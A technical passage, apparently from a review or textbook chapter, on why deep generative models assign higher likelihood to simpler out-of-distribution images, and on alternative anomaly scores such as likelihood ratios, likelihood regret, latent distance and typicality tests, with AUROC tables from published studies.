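The training points nearly all lie about √784 = 28 from the centre, and the unfamiliar ones about √196 = 14. The model assigns higher density to the inner region but almost never generates points there, because the region has so little volume. Log density is 294 nats higher at radius 14 than at radius 28, but halving the radius of a ball in 784 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁷⁸⁴, which lowers log volume by 784 × log 2 = 543 nats. Probability is density times volume, so the net change in log probability is −249 nats, and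 the chance that the model generates a point within 14 of the centre is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

The typical set is the region where the samples do fall. Formally, an input belongs to it if −log m(x) lies within a tolerance ε of its average, which is the model's entropy. For the Gaussian here, this condition becomes

½ |784 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε

A tolerance of 40 nats admits norms from 26.5 to 29.4, a thin shell that contains about 95% of the samples. The centre, which has the highest density, is far outside this shell.

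Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the same thing happens in deep generative models. The all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on their Fashion-MNIST model, but they never saw the model generate one. Their CIFAR-10 model also never generated anything that looked like a house number. Choi and colleagues had considered the same explanation a year earlier and decided that it wasn't a crucial factor.

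### Splitting the likelihood into entropy and mismatch

The 543 and the 249 in this example are instances of two general quantities. Let p and q be the true densities of the training and the unfamiliar data. The entropy of the training distribution is H(P) = −E_P[log p(x)], and its divergence from the model is KL(P ‖ m) = E_P[log p(x) − log m(x)]. Adding the two cancels log p(x):

−E_P[log m(x)] = H(P) + KL(P ‖ m)

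The same holds for Q. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap in mean log-likelihood, training minus unfamiliar:

gap = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ m) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ m)

A detector needs this gap to be positive. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, pointed out that it can be negative even for a perfect model, where KL(P ‖ m) is zero. This happens when the entropy of the training data exceeds that of the unfamiliar data by more than KL(Q ‖ m). In the Gaussian example, the difference in entropy is 543 nats and KL(Q ‖ m) is 249 nats, so the gap is −294 nats.

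Nobody knows the entropy of a set of photographs, but the bits that a model needs for its own kind of data give a rough upper estimate. The two best-known reversals then split as follows, in bits per dimension, using the Glow models of Nalisnick and colleagues:

| | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Fashion-MNIST and MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bits for the training data when each dataset has its own model | 1.41 | 1.70 |
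| Penalty on the unfamiliar data for using the wrong model | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Remaining advantage of the unfamiliar data | 1.08 | 1.13 |

A detector is meant to measure the penalty, but the difference between the datasets is about three times as large for clothes and digits and about four times as large for photographs and house numbers. Training on the simpler dataset reverses the sign of this difference (the first row), so it adds to the penalty, as it did with CIFAR-10 and the shrunken ImageNet images.

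Unfamiliar data can score better on average even if most individual unfamiliar images don't. In a later version of their paper, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often individual inputs score better. Let μ be the unfamiliar data's average advantage in log-likelihood and σ² the sum of the two datasets' log-likelihood variances. Then a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random training input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the Gaussian example, that probability is at least 99.5%.

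If entropy drives the reversal, then raising the entropy of the unfamiliar images should undo it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tried this by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with Glow models of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. As the noise grew, the AUROC rose steadily, and it was close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is only two or three of the 256 brightness levels. They also proved a lower bound on the gap after adding noise of variance σ² to n-dimensional data:

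gap ≥ (n/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/n) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ m)

The first term is the lowest entropy the noisy data can have. In the Gaussian example, the bound reaches zero at σ² = 0.75, where the noisy unfamiliar data have the same variance as the training data.

Adding noise also makes the images less like anything in CIFAR-10, which raises KL(Q ‖ m), and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the first. Another test in the same paper gives better evidence about likelihood itself. A separate pretrained network measured how much each input resembled the training images. Kim and Yoon then replaced each input with pure noise, using stronger noise for inputs with less resemblance, and gave that noise to the flow. Detection was about as good as when they added the noise to the image. Because the pretrained network distinguished the datasets, this result isn't evidence that the flow can detect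 anything, but it does show how closely the flow's likelihood follows the amount of noise.

### Simple images

Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, but a detector has to score individual images. The nearest equivalent for a single image is its complexity, which one can estimate from its compressed file size.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored a dozen datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of one constant colour had the highest average likelihood. Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are all greyscale with large areas of black, came next. Random noise had the lowest likelihood, and traffic signs and a varied collection of small photographs were the next lowest. CIFAR-10 itself was somewhere in the middle.

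They then compared the likelihoods with the compressed size of each image, using three standard compressors, including PNG. Across all the datasets, the correlation was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, whichever compressor they used. Compressed size would therefore rank the images almost as the likelihood does, even though PNG isn't trained on any dataset. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, in the part of their likelihood bound that comes from low levels of noise.

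These correlations are so high partly because the chosen datasets range from blank squares to pure noise. Complexity explains much less when the datasets are similar. CIFAR-100 images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, and the same Glow model's AUROC for telling them apart was 0.582, only slightly better than chance.

Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they averaged the pixels of random-noise images within blocks and enlarged the result to the original size. Blocks one pixel wide leave the noise unchanged, and blocks 32 pixels wide turn the whole image into a single colour. The likelihood rose with every increase in block size, and they concluded that complexity plays a major role. But averaging also reduces variance. The mean of the k² independent pixels in a block k pixels wide has 1/k² of the variance of one pixel, so wider blocks push every image towards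 mid-grey. The analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues predicts the same rise in likelihood from this lower variance, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

All-black images suggest that variance is only part of the explanation. They outscored everything else, even though they are some way from the average Fashion-MNIST image, which has a garment in the middle. However, each pixel in an all-black image is very easy to predict from its neighbors.

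### The same advantage in reconstruction error

Simple images also have an advantage under reconstruction error, even though it involves no density or volume. This is clearest in a linear autoencoder that performs PCA. It keeps d directions and discards the rest, so the squared error of an input is its squared distance from the mean along the discarded directions. If an unfamiliar dataset has the same mean as the training data, its average error is the sum of its variances along those directions. Suppose the network keeps 64 of 784 directions and the unfamiliar data have a quarter of the training variance in each of the other 720. Their average error is then a quarter of the training error, however they are distributed along the 64 directions it keeps.

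In photographs, the discarded directions mostly carry fine detail, which blurring removes. This explains why the VAE in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* reconstructed blurred photographs much more accurately than clean ones. The paper attributes the VAE's bias toward coarse structure to the penalty on its code, which discourages accurate reconstruction of detail. The plain autoencoder in the same experiment kept nearly all the detail, so blurring could barely lower its error.

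The choice of loss can add an advantage of its own. Many image autoencoders use the Bernoulli loss, which treats a pixel value x between 0 and 1 as if it were the probability of a white pixel. If the network outputs y for that pixel, the loss is

−x log y − (1 − x) log(1 − y)

For a given pixel value x, binary cross-entropy is lowest when the output y equals x, but that minimum is zero only if the pixel is pure black or pure white. A grey pixel of 0.5 that the network rebuilds perfectly has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693. A black pixel that it wrongly rebuilds as 0.2 has a loss of −log 0.8 = 0.223, less than a third as much. Squared error would reverse the ranking, giving 0 for the grey pixel and 0.04 for the black one.

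The entropy decomposition also applies to each pixel. For a pixel with value x and reconstruction y, the Bernoulli loss equals the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x, plus the KL divergence between x and y. Only the KL divergence measures how well the network rebuilt the pixel. The entropy depends on the image alone and is lowest for images made of pure black and white pixels.

MNIST digits are mostly black, while Fashion-MNIST clothes contain a lot of grey. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, found that the Bernoulli log-likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.81 with its share of black pixels. They then trained the same autoencoders with each loss. The table gives the AUROC for their plain autoencoder:

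| Trained on | Tested against | Bernoulli loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.230 | 0.978 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.601 | 0.038 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.442 | 0.972 |

For clothes and digits, changing the loss from Bernoulli to squared error removes the reversal completely. Their VAE behaved the same way, going from 0.393 to 0.987. The network trained on clothes turned digits into something like clothes, which raised the squared error but was not detected with the Bernoulli loss. Xiao and colleagues' VAE, also trained on clothes, had rebuilt digits clearly, possibly because its code had 100 numbers and this one's had 20.

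Yong and colleagues conclude that the Bernoulli loss caused the failures that earlier papers reported on this pair, but it can't have caused all of them. Neither Glow nor Xiao and colleagues' VAE, which predicted a distribution over 256 brightness levels for each pixel, used a Bernoulli loss, and both still gave digits the higher likelihood.

When the models are trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, squared error does far worse than the Bernoulli loss. The VAE's AUROCs are 0.045 with squared error and 0.604 with the Bernoulli loss, nearly the same as the plain autoencoder's. The autoencoder's AUROC of 0.038 with squared error means that it rebuilt house numbers better than photographs in about 96 pairs out of 100, which is what one would expect if house numbers contain less detail to lose. Yong and colleagues attribute the result to copying, because the reconstructions of house numbers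 looked just like the inputs, but a network that copied everything equally well would score about 0.5. The choice of training data hardly affected the ranking, since the squared-error AUROCs from training on each of the two datasets add up to 1.01, compared with 1.98 for clothes and digits.

The Bernoulli figure of 0.601 probably doesn't show that the detector works either. SVHN pixels vary less than CIFAR-10 pixels around a similar average, so they tend to be closer to mid-grey, where the loss is high even for a perfect reconstruction. That would offset the lower loss SVHN images get from having little detail. It would also explain why the detector trained on SVHN scored only 0.442.

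### Is the score at fault, or the model?

In the Gaussian example, the score failed even though the model was perfect. Whether the same happens with photographs depends on how much density the true CIFAR-10 distribution assigns to an image of a house number, which no experiment can observe directly.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, put the fault in the score. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how we choose to record the data. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the density at a point becomes

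density of f(x) = density of x / |det J|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Take a single number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density at 0.9 is 1.8, and at 0.1 it is 0.2. If we record x³ instead, the densities at the same two points become 0.74 and 6.67. No information is lost, both densities are exactly right, and the ranking has reversed.

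"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" argues that with unlimited data and a perfect model, a sound method should flag the same objects in any coordinates, but density-based methods don't. For almost any ranking of the inputs, the paper constructs coordinates in which the true density produces that ranking, by changing only one coordinate. It also shows that one can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. So even mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as normalizing flows try to do, doesn't settle which points count as normal.

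In one example, nearly all the pixels are some shade of near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but a density threshold flags only the dark grey ones. The white pixels all fall in a tiny range of colours, while the near-black ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two densities are equal.

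This rules out a guarantee, but it explains the actual reversals less well. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both use ordinary pixel values, which nobody chose to mislead the detector, and the theorem doesn't explain why simple images should be the ones that score higher. PixelCNN is harder still to explain this way. It assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling the values doesn't change their probabilities, yet it shows the same reversal. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't carry over directly to such data, but they reply that the choice of how to divide the world into discrete values is just as arbitrary.

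In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these high scores to errors in the model. They argue that even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never include a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero in any coordinate system. A perfect model would therefore detect every house number, and a model that gives them a high likelihood must be wrong.

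They also argue against the typical set as an explanation, since it requires images of house numbers to have some density under the true distribution. If the two distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect. The best possible score is p(x)/q(x), where p is the true density and q is the density of the out-of-distribution inputs. A model that had wrongly learned a density proportional to this ratio would therefore detect those inputs better than one that had learned p exactly.

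A point in the typical set may also come from a different distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score based on P, there are other distributions whose scores are distributed exactly like those of P, so a detector using that score can do no better than chance against them. In the Gaussian example, moving each training point onto the first coordinate axis, at the same distance from the centre, puts all the points on one line in the 784-dimensional space but leaves their likelihoods unchanged, so both a low-likelihood rule and a typicality rule will miss them.

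*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes a much simpler case of misestimation, fitting a single Gaussian to data that don't follow one. If half the data lie near −1 and half near 1, the best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no data.

A deep generative model can fit new CIFAR-10 images well and generate plausible ones, yet still score house numbers higher, because an extremely small error is enough to cause the reversal. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 is perfect except that it assigns 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability to house numbers, distributed as in Glow's SVHN model. A house number then takes at most 1,020 bits more to encode than it would under the SVHN model, which is the 0.33 bits per dimension in the table above multiplied by 3,072 values. It would still take about 3,300 fewer bits than the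 average photograph. The error lowers the training log-likelihood by about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ nats per image, which no test on CIFAR-10 images could detect, and the model would never generate a house number in practice. Zhang and colleagues likewise demonstrate that a model can generate good samples and score well on held-out data while failing at detection.

Le Lan and Dinh question the premise that the true density is zero. Real images contain noise, and even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every possible image some density. This is right in principle, but that density may be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level and a house number typically differs from every noise-free CIFAR-10 image by 20 levels per value. The noise would then give the house number a negative log-likelihood of about 200 nats, or nearly 290 bits, per value, while Glow gives it 2.4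 bits per value. For noise to explain the reversal, house numbers would have to be much closer to possible CIFAR-10 images than they appear to be.

Another reply is that the same models succeed when scored differently. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) proposes a test that generalizes the typical-set idea, and argues from the test's good results on the usual dataset pairs that failures of plain likelihood are not unequivocal evidence against the models. Zhang and colleagues answer that such tests may work by compensating for the models' errors. The success of a new score is consistent with both explanations.

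### High density, almost no mass

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the strengths of both explanations. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem co-wrote the paper, although it departs from their entropy argument, which assumes that the two datasets overlap. The team agrees with Zhang and colleagues that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs probably don't overlap, but denies that the models fit badly.

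Their main example is a density in three dimensions with two parts. The first part is a flat sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The second is a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The thread gets only a small share δ of the probability. At the centre of each part, the densities are proportional to

sheet: (1 − δ) / (σ²ε)  thread: δ / (σε²)

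The thread has a higher density than the sheet whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, only one sample in a million comes from the thread, but its density is about a thousand times higher.

The sheet stands for the training data and the thread for simpler, unfamiliar data. Kamkari and colleagues measure simplicity by local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point without leaving the high-density region. This dimension is two on the sheet and one on the thread, which gives a reason why the reversal favors simpler data. If a model assigned high density to data of higher dimension than the training set, the region containing that data would have a large volume and therefore a large probability, so the model would generate such data. Only a lower-dimensional region can have both high density and negligible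 probability.

In a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothes but lower estimated dimension. In a flow trained on MNIST, clothes had lower likelihoods than digits. The paper builds a detector that combines likelihood and estimated dimension.

Kamkari and colleagues also found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its own generated images notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. The flow's density is by definition correct for images it generates, so there is no estimation error for them, yet likelihood still ranks the digits higher. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence that poor fit is not the cause. That evidence is limited, because Zhang and colleagues are concerned with the density at the digits, which can be wrong however good the generated clothes are. The finding does show that high density and negligible probability occur together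 in real flows, as in the thread.

The geometry does not explain why a thin region of high density should run through MNIST in particular, since a model could place such regions anywhere without affecting its fit. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap with MNIST might look like an unbelievable coincidence, and they appeal to the local features that Kirichenko and Schirrmeister had studied. Dimension is also hard to measure. Strictly speaking, a flow has full dimension everywhere, so estimating a lower one requires deciding which directions are thin enough to ignore. For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues' estimates differ greatly from those of established methods, and their detector probably works because it needs only the ranking of the estimates.

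These positions conflict less than they seem to. A model that puts 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability in the wrong place has misestimated the distribution, as Zhang and colleagues maintain, and that place is also a region of high density and almost no mass. The positions differ mainly on the remedy. If the model is at fault, it needs to be better, but we can't expect ordinary training to improve it in this respect, because errors this small don't show up in the training likelihood. For example, Just and Ghosal's larger flow fitted Fashion-MNIST better but detected MNIST worse. If the score is at fault, one can keep the model and compute a different score from it.

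A plain autoencoder can reconstruct house numbers better than the photographs it was trained on because house numbers have less detail to lose. This doesn't mean it has misestimated anything, since training only minimizes error on the photographs. A density model can put density in the wrong place because its density must integrate to one. Squared error has no such constraint, so a closer fit to the photographs gives no reason to expect the error on house numbers to rise.

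## Can a trained model be scored in a way that separates near inputs?

Since 2018, researchers have proposed many other scores computed from a trained model, and several of them reverse the two best-known failures, MNIST under a Fashion-MNIST model and SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model. But the datasets in each pair are not near in meaning. Some of the scores also have a setting that the researchers chose by looking at results on the unfamiliar data, which an engineer with only familiar data could not do.

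### Dividing out what images have in common

The ideal density ratio needs the density of the unfamiliar source, which nobody knows. A second model can stand in for it if it captures only what most images share. Write m(x) for the main model's probability and b(x) for the stand-in's. The anomaly score is then

s(x) = log b(x) − log m(x)

An image of a house number is easy for both models, so its simplicity adds about the same amount to both terms and mostly cancels. The remainder is roughly how much the training on familiar data helped with that image.

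In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren and colleagues (2019) make the stand-in by replacing a random share of the pixels in the training images with random values and training a second model on the result. They think of an image as a background plus a meaningful part, and expect the noise to destroy the meaningful part while leaving the background's statistics usable. In their comparison, Havtorn and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.994 for MNIST and 0.930 for SVHN with PixelCNN, but they object that the method was tuned on a known OOD dataset. The method also requires training two models.

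The method does not transfer well to autoencoders. Xiao and colleagues applied it to VAEs, tried corrupting 10, 20 and 30% of the pixels, and kept the best setting. The AUROC was 0.924 for MNIST but 0.265 for SVHN. They suggest that a VAE's bottleneck already smooths out the background, which leaves little difference between the two models.

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the stand-in, so there is nothing extra to train. If L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, their score is

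s(x) = −log₂ m(x) − L(x)

With Glow and the FLIF compressor, this gave AUROCs of 0.998 for MNIST and 0.950 for SVHN. The choice of compressor can matter a lot. For MNIST under Xiao and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST VAE, the AUROC was 0.946 with PNG and 0.553 with JPEG2000.

In both of the usual pairs, the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training data. When they are more complex, their complexity helps the detector, and subtracting it removes that advantage. Xiao and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN and found that the corrected score had an AUROC of only 0.518 on CIFAR-10. For a VAE trained on SVHN, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.982, and the PNG correction lowered it to 0.524.

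They also report that the correction fails almost completely on random noise, with an AUROC of 0.032 for the CIFAR-10 VAE and PNG. Mixed units may partly explain this. The paper lists the VAE's average for noise as 5.98 bits per value, but each value is equally likely to be any of 256 levels, so no probability model can average fewer than 8 bits. The figure makes sense in natural-log units, where the minimum is 5.55. If the subtraction combined a VAE score in those units with a PNG score in bits, it gave the compressor too much weight.

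Zhang and colleagues, who built the PixelCNN that can use only nearby pixels, take that local model as the stand-in. They assume that the full model is a product of two parts,

p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

where Z is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing the full model by the local one therefore leaves the non-local part. The full model's saving of 86 bits on an item of clothing becomes a loss of about 8 bits on a digit, and its saving of 400 bits on a CIFAR-10 photograph falls to about 60 on a face and nothing on a house number. The local window has to stay small, because a local model with a large enough window is the full model, and the score is then the same for every image.

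| Trained on | Tested against | Full PixelCNN likelihood | Full-to-local ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.361 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |

The CelebA result is the most interesting, since Serrà and colleagues' score reached only 0.736 there with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN. But Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, saying that both contain some of CIFAR-10's classes. That isn't strictly true of CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are separate from CIFAR-10's ten, and leaving it out means they didn't test the nearest pair of datasets in common use.

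### Generating the fine detail instead of reading it

Havtorn and colleagues need only one model, a hierarchical VAE. With three layers of codes, its decoder draws the top code z₃ from the prior, then z₂ from a distribution that depends on z₃, then z₁ from one that depends on z₂, and finally the image. The score measures what an image loses when the model has to generate the fine detail in the lowest codes instead of reading it from the image. For one image, the procedure is:

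1. Encode the image into all its codes and compute the ordinary ELBO.
2. Keep the codes above layer k, which we can call u, and discard the lowest k, which we can call v.
3. Generate new low codes v from u with the model's own distribution p(v|u).
4. Compute a second lower bound on the log-likelihood with these codes, and subtract it from the first.

The second bound and the score, which the paper calls a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), are

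B_k(x) = E[log p(x|u, v) + log p(u) − log q(u|x)]

LLR_k(x) = ELBO(x) − B_k(x)

where E averages over u from the encoder and v from p(v|u). Each bound falls short of log p(x) by a KL divergence from the true distribution over codes:

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(u, v|x) ‖ p(u, v|x))

B_k(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(u|x) p(v|u) ‖ p(u, v|x))

Subtracting one from the other cancels log p(x), the quantity that favoured the wrong images:

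LLR_k(x) = KL(q(u|x) p(v|u) ‖ p(u, v|x)) − KL(q(u, v|x) ‖ p(u, v|x))

The first divergence is large when the generated detail doesn't suit the image. The second is the encoder's ordinary error, and a tighter ELBO that averages over many sampled codes shrinks it towards zero.

The loss should be small for a shoe, because the model can generate plausible detail from the coarse codes, and large for a digit. The table gives the average loss in bits per dimension, calculated from Havtorn and colleagues' reported bounds. The first model has three layers of codes and the second has four.

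| Trained on | k | Loss on training source | Unfamiliar data | Loss on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.056 | MNIST | 0.284 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.159 | MNIST | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 14.1 | SVHN | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50.6 | SVHN | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 72.0 | SVHN | 91.3 |

With k = 1, the CIFAR-10 model's ranking is still reversed. Photographs lose more than house numbers, presumably because they have more fine detail. So cancelling log p(x) does not fully remove the advantage of simple images, and the result depends on k.

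With the best k, the AUROC for MNIST rose from 0.268 to 0.984, using 250 sampled codes per image. For SVHN it rose from 0.083 to 0.811, and a ten-layer model called BIVA reached 0.891. For KMNIST under the Fashion-MNIST model, the AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.974. When the model had trained on SVHN, the score detected CIFAR-10 slightly less well than the plain ELBO (0.939 against 0.992).

Havtorn and colleagues picked the k that gave the highest AUROC for each unfamiliar dataset, which was 1 for MNIST and 2 for SVHN. For practical use, they suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any of the values is unusual, but they didn't use this rule for their published figures. The rule can also raise the number of false alarms, since three checks that each flag 5% of familiar images could together flag up to 15% unless the designer makes each one stricter.

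The score also relies on unfamiliar inputs differing in their high-level features. Havtorn and colleagues expect it to fail when the difference is in low-level statistics, as with a blurred photograph. It takes fairly little compute, since a model with L layers needs L − 1 passes per image and can process images in batches.

Detection also depends on how the designer divides the code between layers. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, fix the total number of code dimensions and make each layer r times the size of the one below. A budget of 224 over three layers becomes 202, 20 and 2 with r = 0.1, or 128, 64 and 32 with r = 0.5. With r = 0.1, images rebuilt from the top layer alone were almost uninformative. They report that tuning r improves detection on several datasets, and that the best r for one training set carries over to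 different unfamiliar sets. They also prove that a best r exists, but the proof relies on an unknown function relating a layer's size to its usefulness, so finding the best r requires detection results on some unfamiliar data.

### Refitting the encoder to one image

A VAE's encoder learns to produce good codes for the training images on average. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that it should already be nearly optimal for a familiar image, while an unfamiliar one should gain more from an encoder adjusted to it alone. They call the gain likelihood regret:

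LR(x) = max over q of ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; trained encoder)

The calculation first estimates the image's log-likelihood under the trained VAE. It then copies the encoder, freezes the decoder, and takes 100 gradient steps on the copy to raise the ELBO of this one image. The score is the log-likelihood estimated with the adjusted encoder minus the first estimate. A variant leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and adjusts only the mean and variance of the code, for 300 steps.

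Refitting the encoder can't change log p(x), which depends only on the decoder and the prior, so any gain in the ELBO must come from a smaller KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Regret therefore measures how poorly the original encoder approximated that posterior, and like the LLR, it excludes the likelihood itself.

In a first trial on 1,000 images from each dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.165 to 0.999 for MNIST and from 0.161 to 0.876 for SVHN. The main experiment, with 5,000 images each, gave 0.988 for MNIST and 0.875 for SVHN. KMNIST reached 0.994. The gains were smaller for LSUN (0.494 to 0.691) and CelebA (0.465 to 0.714), whose photographs have textures similar to CIFAR-10's. A threshold that catches 80% of the LSUN images would also flag 46% of the CIFAR-10 images.

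The bottleneck is essential. When Xiao and colleagues also let the decoder adjust, the AUROC fell to 0.124 for MNIST and 0.195 for SVHN, because a free decoder can overfit to any image, familiar or not. The score is also slow to compute because each image needs its own optimization. In their tests this took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating a likelihood, but Havtorn and colleagues point out that it would take a lot of computation for large hierarchical models.

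### Distance from the training codes

To catch inputs that a network rebuilds well from a code far outside the training range, Denouden and colleagues proposed adding a distance in latent space to the reconstruction error. If μ is the mean of the training codes and Σ their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance of a code z is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

It counts how many standard deviations z is from the mean, allowing for correlations between the numbers in the code. In the example with pairs of equal numbers, the training codes 1, 2 and 3 have mean 2 and sample standard deviation 1, so (10, 10), whose code is 10, gets a distance of 8. The full score is

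s(x) = α D(f(x)) + β × reconstruction error

where α and β are one over the standard deviation of each quantity on held-out familiar images. This needs no unfamiliar data and adds almost no computation.

Unlike most scores of this kind, the combined score was tested on near inputs from the start, with one MNIST digit as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. At the code width that was best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error for eight of the ten digits. AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 when the model was trained on 3s, and from 0.778 to 0.836 when it was trained on 8s. For 5s, where the code was only two numbers wide, AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802, so the average over all ten digits rose only from 0.917 to 0.928.

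Denouden and colleagues' results at other widths make a better case for the method. With 2s as the training digit:

| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | With latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 32 | 0.738 | 0.932 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

The combined score hardly changes when the code's width is between 4 and 64 numbers. This helps because a designer with only familiar data has no good way to choose the width. The benefit disappears when the code is very wide.

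The method did badly on photographs. Xiao and colleagues applied it to their VAEs and got 0.877 for MNIST and 0.955 for KMNIST with the Fashion-MNIST model, but only 0.279 for SVHN, 0.527 for LSUN and 0.576 for CelebA with the CIFAR-10 model. One likely weakness is that the distance assumes the codes form a single cluster. If the familiar data form two groups with codes near 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and an input that blends the two groups gets the lowest distance.

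### Typicality needs a batch

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea of the typical set into a test that looks for likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. They apply it to a batch of M inputs and flag the batch if

|(1/M) Σᵢ −log m(xᵢ) − H| > ε

H is an estimate of the model's entropy, computed as the average of −log m(x) over the training images. ε is set by drawing many batches of size M from held-out familiar images and choosing the value that 99% of the batches stay within, so the test needs no unfamiliar data.

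The test needs a batch because the likelihoods of individual familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Averaging the scores of M independent images divides the standard deviation by √M. If unfamiliar images score one standard deviation higher than familiar ones on average, the difference is easy to miss in one image, but in the average of ten images it is 3.2 standard deviations. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

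| Model | Trained on | Tested against | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| VAE | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| PixelCNN | Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

PixelCNN assigned NotMNIST images almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as images of clothes, so a larger batch did not help. The same happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 average was even closer to H than the average for new faces, so any ε that flagged the CIFAR-10 images would also have flagged the faces.

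Nalisnick and colleagues also tried the test on a near pair, giving CIFAR-100 images to a model trained on CIFAR-10. Even with 150 images in a batch, the test flagged only about 20% of the CIFAR-100 batches.

A detector for a vehicle or a scanner usually has to judge one input at a time. Judging images in batches helps only if most of the images in a batch come from the same unfamiliar source, because one unfamiliar image in a batch of ten shifts the average a tenth as much as ten would.

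### Reconstruction error in a flow

Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, brought back reconstruction error in an unexpected place. A normalizing flow f is invertible, so mapping an image to its latent point and back should return exactly the same image. In practice computers round numbers, and the error has the bound

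‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖

where δ_z and δ_x are the rounding errors in the two directions and Lip(f⁻¹) is how strongly the inverse can magnify small changes near this input. Osada and colleagues argue that the magnification is largest just outside the region of familiar images, where the density drops abruptly. For inputs much further away, they attribute large errors to lost precision, because the flow assigns such inputs extremely small probabilities.

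They then add a penalty for latent points whose length is far from √d, the typical length in a d-dimensional standard Gaussian. The method moves the latent point z along its own direction by λξ, with

ξ = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

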